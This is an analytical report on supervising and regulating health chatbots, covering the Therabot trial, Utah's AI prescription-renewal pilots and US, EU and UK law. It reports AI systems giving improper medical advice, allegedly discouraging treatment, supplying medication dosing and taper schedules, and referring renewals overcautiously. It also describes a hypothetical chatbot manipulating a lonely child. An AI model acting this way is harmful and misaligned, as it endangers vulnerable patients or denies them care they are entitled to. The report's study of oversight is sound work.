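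The therapy chatbot Therabot sent its replies without approval, and staff read them afterward. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues gave 106 adults access to Therabot for four weeks and put 104 on a waiting list. The participants had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% among those with access. Staff contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written, such as medical advice it should not have given.

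The Therabot trial had about one staff contact for every four users, and it excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic. A company that copied Therabot but dropped the staff could not cite the trial as evidence that its product is safe. But the trial can't show how much the staff contributed, because no group used Therabot unsupervised.

### Utah's plan to reduce review in stages

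Utah is testing how much human review can safely be reduced. A state office can temporarily suspend particular state rules for a company. In its first medical pilot, the office let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

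In the first phase of Doctronic's Utah pilot, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends renewals directly and the company checks 10% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The third phase relies on random samples. If reviewers catch 70% of the harmful renewals they see, then with a 10% sample they would catch only 7% of all harmful renewals, after the orders have gone out. Pharmacists can still question a renewal, so they become the main human check.

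Doctronic's results for the first five months, published in May 2026, cover the phase with full review. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the first doctor asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, who considered the referral too cautious in 31% of those cases.

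These figures mean that for every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 720 renewals, including about 22 that neither doctor approved. Without review, those 22 would have gone to a pharmacy. They were not necessarily dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in an update after about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analyses, which it had given to the state, rated the disagreements no worse than "minor-to-moderate risk".

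The 97% figure favors the AI because a second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned. Automation bias makes wrong approvals the more likely mistake, but nobody rechecked the approved cases. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and relied on information that its AI had gathered. The state has since started an independent review. In its *Healthcare AI* slides, the state told the medical board that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but two doctors who read the same incomplete history can make the same mistake.

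The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone don't show that the system is safe to use independently, and that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the pilot only after it had started, similarly warned that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it had vetted the company's safety plan thoroughly. The pilot continued, and the board and the state set up a joint working group.

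Some of the criticism led to changes. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the system should need access to a patient's medical record, and the state later listed better record access among its improvements. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can cause dangerous ones.

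The most useful change to the rules for ending review is that Doctronic must now complete 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before the second phase, rather than 250 in total. The state must still approve the move. If all 250 went well, the failure rate for that group could still be as high as 1.2%. Under the old rule, a group with only 25 of the 250 prescriptions could have had a failure rate of 11% without any failures appearing. Even 1.2% is high for a drug that could kill someone, so the required number of prescriptions should depend on the medicine.

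Seven months into the pilot, doctors were still approving every renewal, so no results have been published from the phase that matters most, in which the AI acts first. Future results may miss some harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report harmful outcomes it becomes aware of, but a patient who ends up in the hospital may never tell the company.

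The company also has a reason to send fewer cases to doctors, since each one takes up a doctor's time. The state says its agreements are written so that a company gains nothing by doing this. But Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals where the system had been too cautious. This would save patients unnecessary delays, but could also lead the system to approve some renewals that a doctor should review.

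Two later pilots show that the right amount of review depends on the treatment. In one, Legion Health's system renews psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that the system must refer patients with any sign of suicidal thoughts or mania to a person. Urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within "24 business hours". If a business day has eight hours, that could mean three working days, which is far too long for someone who is suicidal.

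Nolla Health's app, which started in September, goes further than renewals by issuing first prescriptions for acne creams. It excludes minors, pregnant women and severe cases. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a first stage in which a doctor approves prescriptions for 100 patients, a second in which doctors check prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them, and a third in which they check a sample weekly. The state's description has two doctors approving each prescription at first, then weekly checks, then monthly ones. Patients should at least be able to find out which description is correct. Checking prescriptions after they are issued is reasonable for acne creams, because a patient can stop using an unsuitable one with little harm done, but it would be a poor choice for a child's insulin.

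### Decisions people want to keep

Some decisions are harder to hand over than a prescription because they depend on noticing how someone reacts. In *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment*, Dogan, Geijer-Simpson and colleagues (2026) asked 14 parents and professionals about robots that would play games with children aged 8 to 11 and look for signs of poor mental health. Two were parents of children with developmental language disorder, which makes it hard to understand or use speech. Of the 12 professionals, five work with such children and seven support refugee children.

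The participants liked the idea of a playful robot, but wanted people to make some of the decisions. They wanted someone in the room to know and follow the procedure if a child disclosed abuse, and an adult to decide when a child was distressed or had had enough. One professional doubted that a robot could tell when a child with a language disorder just needs more time to answer. One parent thought a robot shouldn't ask about painful feelings at all. Dogan and colleagues also recommend that people keep control of any judgment about a child's emotions that affects clinical decisions, because language models can misread children from other cultures or with disabilities.

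Children may also tell the robot less when an adult is present. Several participants expected children to speak more freely to a robot because they wouldn't be trying to please a grown-up. The participants also wanted children to know that other people would see what they told the robot, which is honest but may make them more guarded.

These are the opinions of 14 adults, none of whom had seen the robot work with a child. An earlier experiment suggests why a flagging system would not be enough. In *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions*, Abbasi, Laban and colleagues (2024) had 40 children talk to a robot over video in three sessions, and proposed that such robots could flag worrying observations for mental health practitioners. The robot's assessments distinguished children with better wellbeing from those with worse among both boys and girls in the first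 session, but only among boys in the second. The study included only 20 girls, so this difference may be due to chance. If it isn't, a practitioner who saw only the flagged cases from the second session could have missed girls who needed help.

### The cost of checking and the cost of no service

Human reviewers cannot approve every answer the largest chatbots give. If the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week sent only one question each, and a reviewer spent one minute on each answer, the reviews would take 5 million hours a week, which is full-time work for 125,000 people. Many of them would have to be doctors and nurses, who would then have less time for their own patients.

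Although too little human review harms some users, requiring too much can leave others without help. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy estimates that up to 500,000 of the state's residents lack adequate access to mental health care. Someone who runs out of an antidepressant because no doctor is free to renew it may relapse. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, says that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. But the pilot has not shown that faster renewals reduce this problem. After three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefit and had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

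An imaginary clinic shows how the choice depends on the benefit. It has enough staff to approve answers for 1,000 people, while 10,000 want help and would otherwise get none. Each person asks one question, and the error and catch rates are the same as before. The last two columns give the number of people whom the service saves from harm, minus the number it harms:

| Method | People served | Harmful answers received | Net benefit if the service saves 5% from harm | Net benefit if it saves 1% |
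|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every answer | 1,000 | 6 | 44 | 4 |
| Review of flagged answers | 10,000 | 88 | 412 | 12 |
| No review | 10,000 | 200 | 300 | −100 |

Reviewing flagged answers works best in both cases and requires people to read only 650 answers. Even providing the service without review is much better than turning 9,000 people away if the benefit is 5%, but it is worse than having no service if the benefit is 1%.

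The advantage depends heavily on how many harmful answers the filter flags. If it flagged only 40% of them, 144 would get through, and with a benefit of 1% the service would do more harm than good. The calculation also counts every harm equally, although a fatal overdose is far worse than an unnecessary visit to a doctor. A clinic could have a person approve every answer about children's doses and other questions where a mistake may be irreversible, and use a filter for the rest.

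It also assumes that people who don't get the service get nothing, which is often untrue. In Bean's trial, the control group used search engines and the NHS website and chose the right level of care about as well as the people who used language models. A company that wants to justify less human review by pointing to people without a doctor should show that its product helps them more than the free websites they already use.

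## What do laws and regulators require?

American law doesn't require a company to show that a health chatbot helps people before releasing it, unless the chatbot counts as a medical device. European law is similar. Companies describe most chatbots in this field as general assistants, companions or wellness products, so whether they must provide this evidence depends largely on whether regulators accept that description.

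### One chatbot, two descriptions

In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, judges intent mainly from the maker's labels, instructions and advertising.

If a company sells a chatbot for teenagers as "a friendly companion for everyday stress", it is probably a general wellness product, which the FDA leaves alone if the risk is low. If the company sells the identical program as "a treatment for panic disorder", it is a medical device and would normally need the FDA's permission before sale. Suppose a 16-year-old tells the chatbot that her heart sometimes races for no reason, and it teaches her a breathing exercise. If she has a heart condition, the program misses it under either description.

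A disclaimer doesn't always protect the company. If advertisements for the stress companion showed teenagers recovering from panic disorder, the FDA could treat it as a medical device even if every screen displayed "not medical advice".

The maker's claims have recently become more important. According to *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), by the American law firm Covington, the FDA used to treat any wearable that estimated blood pressure as a medical device, because the measurement is so closely tied to a disease. In January 2026, the agency dropped that approach and began to look at what the maker claims.

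The "intended use" test fits chatbots badly because people use them for things their makers never advertised. *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, from the research institute Data & Society, reports that people regularly use language models as mental health tools, and that this complicates the idea of an intended use.

Quincy Martin, a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, thinks the existing test covers ChatGPT Health because the product's intended use includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them to care. OpenAI says the product is not for diagnosis or treatment. Martin's reading is plausible, since OpenAI invites people to connect their medical records and ask what is wrong, but only the FDA or a court can settle the question.

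### The FDA has not yet set rules for health chatbots

The FDA has shown little interest in regulating general chatbots. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said in January 2026 that "we're not going to outrun that lion" when software simply provides information, as ChatGPT or Google does. MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools* reports that he still wanted to guard against major safety concerns. The agency also loosened its policy on software that advises clinicians. Such software can be exempt from regulation if the clinician can independently review the reasons for a recommendation. A chatbot for parents or patients can't use that exemption, so its maker must rely on the wellness policy or present the product as general information.

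In August, the FDA published a discussion paper that sorts AI functions by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. A chatbot that explains what a blood test measures would rank low on both, while one that changes a child's insulin dose by itself would rank high. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices or how much evidence each level of risk requires.

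The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* has no legal force. The agency states on its web page for the paper that the document is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. It received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The main guidance took several years to appear after a similar paper on AI devices in 2019.

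The FDA had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care by November 2026, according to a *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress. Two companies advertise that their chatbots have an FDA designation, but the designation only speeds up the agency's review and doesn't guarantee approval. The FDA's outside advisers have discussed what such products would have to prove. *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) describes advisers who seemed shocked by some of the agency's questions and were at times speechless.

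### State laws on therapy and companionship

Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Professionals may use AI for paperwork, but may not let it make treatment decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada passed a similar law the same year.

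The Illinois law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so the panic disorder product would be illegal there without a licensed therapist, but the stress companion might be legal. The law is also hard to apply to general chatbots that never mention therapy, although many more teenagers use them. The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025) reports that some mental health apps responded by blocking users in the states concerned, while others stayed available. A ban that removes specialized apps but leaves general chatbots could push people toward products with less clinical input.

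California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must tell users that it is software. The operator must also publish and follow a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

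California's SB 243 would do little to protect a 15-year-old with anorexia who gives a false age if the operator believes it. The law also doesn't require health advice to be accurate or suitable for the user, so a companion chatbot could recommend that she weigh herself daily without violating the law.

Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws in 2026 that take effect on January 1, 2027. Washington's law also restricts manipulative techniques that keep minors talking or make them emotionally attached, which comes closer to the harm families describe in the lawsuits over self-harm. States can also use older laws. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general brought the first enforcement action against a major companion chatbot provider, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care*. The attorney general alleges, among other things, that the provider's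 characters gave minors mental health advice without a professional degree.

Federal action on minors has gone less far. The GUARD Act, a bill senators introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks, but it has not become law. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for effects on children, but this inquiry sets no rules. COPPA, which applies nationally, covers the data of children under 13, not the advice they receive.

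In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his administration's policy, and asked for a proposal for a federal law to override them. The proposal is supposed to exempt child safety laws. That exemption would protect much of the state legislation on AI companions, but probably not a ban on AI therapy for adults.

### The European Union

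The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A system violates the ban only if it materially distorts the person's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, even if the company did not intend it.

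A companion chatbot could violate the ban if it learned that a 13-year-old was lonely and seriously harmed her by telling her that it would suffer if she went to see her friends. A chatbot that told her father the wrong dose of fever medicine would not violate it, because a mistake doesn't exploit anyone's vulnerability. The ban doesn't list illness as a vulnerability. A long-term psychiatric condition may count as a disability, but a first, brief psychotic episode might not.

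The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it, but they do not have to approve every answer. This requirement suits a hospital better than a consumer app, where the patient may be the only person present.

Whether a health chatbot is high-risk under the AI Act usually depends on medical device law, which starts from the maker's stated purpose. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in class IIa or higher, and an independent body must assess it before sale. The Norwegian Directorate of Health explains that devices in these classes often count as high-risk under the AI Act. If it is unclear how medical device law applies to a product, its status under the AI Act is therefore unclear too, and the directorate gives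 therapy chatbots as an example.

EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties. For most high-risk systems outside regulated products, the agreement moved the start date from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2, 2028, but medical device law already applies to them.

The imaginary chatbot would face these rules under its two descriptions:

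| Law | "A friendly companion for everyday stress" | "A treatment for panic disorder" |
|---|---|---|
| US device law | Probably exempt as low-risk wellness | Normally needs FDA permission before sale |
| Illinois therapy law | Possibly legal | Illegal without a licensed professional |
| California SB 243 | Applies if it can sustain a relationship | Applies on the same condition |
| EU device law | Probably doesn't apply | Independent assessment before sale |
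| EU AI Act | Ban on exploiting vulnerability | The same ban, and human oversight from August 2028 |

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its medical device rules also depend on the purpose the maker intends for the product, and the device regulator has said that a general language model with no medical claims is unlikely to qualify as a medical device. Even a product that qualifies may get little outside scrutiny, because the rules in Great Britain have long placed much medical software in the lowest class, where makers largely certify their own products.

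The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires many services to protect children from content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with each other, but a one-to-one companion chatbot can fall outside it. The government announced in February 2026 that it would close this gap for illegal content. That change alone would not cover most bad health advice, because most of it is legal.

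### Guidance without legal force

International bodies recommend more than most laws require, but nobody can enforce their recommendations. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends randomized trials, not only laboratory tests, to show that an AI system for clinical use performs better than the alternatives. In its guidance on AI and children, updated in December 2025, UNICEF asks governments and companies to protect children's safety, privacy and fair treatment. The guidance is based on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which is binding on the countries that have ratified it, but the United States has not ratified it.

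The Norwegian directorate's report on language models in health care is not binding either, but it describes binding rules. Health workers in Norway who use AI for a medical purpose must use a product with a CE mark, the maker's declaration that it meets European requirements. This rule does not apply to patients. A doctor who used a general chatbot to diagnose a child could therefore be breaking the law, but the child's parents may ask the same chatbot the same question. The directorate warns that such use by patients is most dangerous for those who have no contact with health services. It also suggests that health services could offer an alternative without AI to any group of patients the AI might discriminate against.

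### Lawsuits over unlicensed medical advice

Some American plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT practices medicine without a license. If courts agree, OpenAI's claims about its intended use would matter less.

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on July 22, 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that came before a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that nearly killed him. Quartz (2026) reports that his eight claims include negligence and violations of consumer protection and privacy laws, and that he wants the court to suspend ChatGPT Health. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company did not design ChatGPT to substitute for a health professional, according to a CBS report quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026).

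OpenAI's answer resembles the argument that keeps a general chatbot outside device law. It may be less effective here, because Winters can argue that what ChatGPT did requires a license, whatever OpenAI designed it to do. *AI in Health Care*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that he relies on negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a law meant to protect people like the plaintiff can itself show carelessness. But legislators wrote medical licensing laws with people in mind, and the court has not decided whether software, or the company behind it, can break them. Winters would also have to prove that, without the chatbot, he would have gone to a doctor in time.

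Similar cases have followed. David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington State, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose psychiatric medicines and gave him dosing instructions before he was hospitalized with mental health problems (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In an earlier suit over a fatal overdose, the family also relies on a California law that prohibits AI from presenting its advice as that of a licensed professional (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). No court has yet ruled on whether these allegations are true.

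### Approval before release or liability afterward

The main argument for approval is that it can prevent an injury, whereas a lawsuit can only compensate someone after it happens. Approval also makes the company produce evidence before anyone depends on the product. A regulator can demand separate results for children or for people with kidney disease, which no single user could obtain.

Approval requirements also have drawbacks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would have to follow the rules, but delay does harm people who have no doctor. Approval is also only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told the FDA's advisers that the agency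 had cleared some digital devices after limited review or despite emerging concerns.

Even a strict approval process wouldn't cover general chatbots or companion chatbots for stress, and normal-sized trials can't detect rare harms. An approved product can also change later if it runs on another company's model and that company updates the model. The FDA is now asking how device makers could detect such updates.

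Companies can be held liable for products that no regulator has reviewed, which gives them a reason to fix problems that only they know about. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups are lobbying the FDA to hold developers responsible, because developers are best placed to evaluate their tools. The case for developer responsibility is even stronger with consumer chatbots, where no doctor is involved.

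Lawsuits give companies little incentive to fix flaws if few injured people sue. Suppose a flaw will injure 100 people at a cost of $100,000 each, and the company could prevent that $10 million of harm with a $2 million fix. If only ten people realize that the chatbot contributed, sue and win, the company pays $1 million, which is less than the cost of the fix. Punitive damages or bad publicity could make leaving the flaw more expensive than fixing it.

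Many people harmed by a chatbot would never sue. A teenager who hides her illness also hides the evidence she would need to sue. Liability is especially weak against bias, because a poor patient who was advised to wait doesn't know that a rich patient with the same symptoms was advised to get a scan. Even if someone sues, a small toy company may have no money left to pay damages.

Europe is making it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by defective software. An EU directive on defective products, which expressly includes software, applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A court can presume part of what the person has to show if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The EU withdrew a narrower proposed directive on AI liability in 2025 because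 member states couldn't agree.

In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the FDA's strictest form of approval for medical devices blocks many state-law lawsuits over a device's safety. Patients injured by a device with this approval may therefore have less chance of compensation than those injured by an unreviewed chatbot. The FDA's easier routes to market generally don't block these lawsuits.

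The FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty about a product before release if the company monitors it closely afterward. A pilot called TEMPO already works somewhat like this for chronic disease technology. Manufacturers can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorization before sale, while they collect data on how patients do. This could bring useful products to patients sooner, but the first patients would bear more of the risk.
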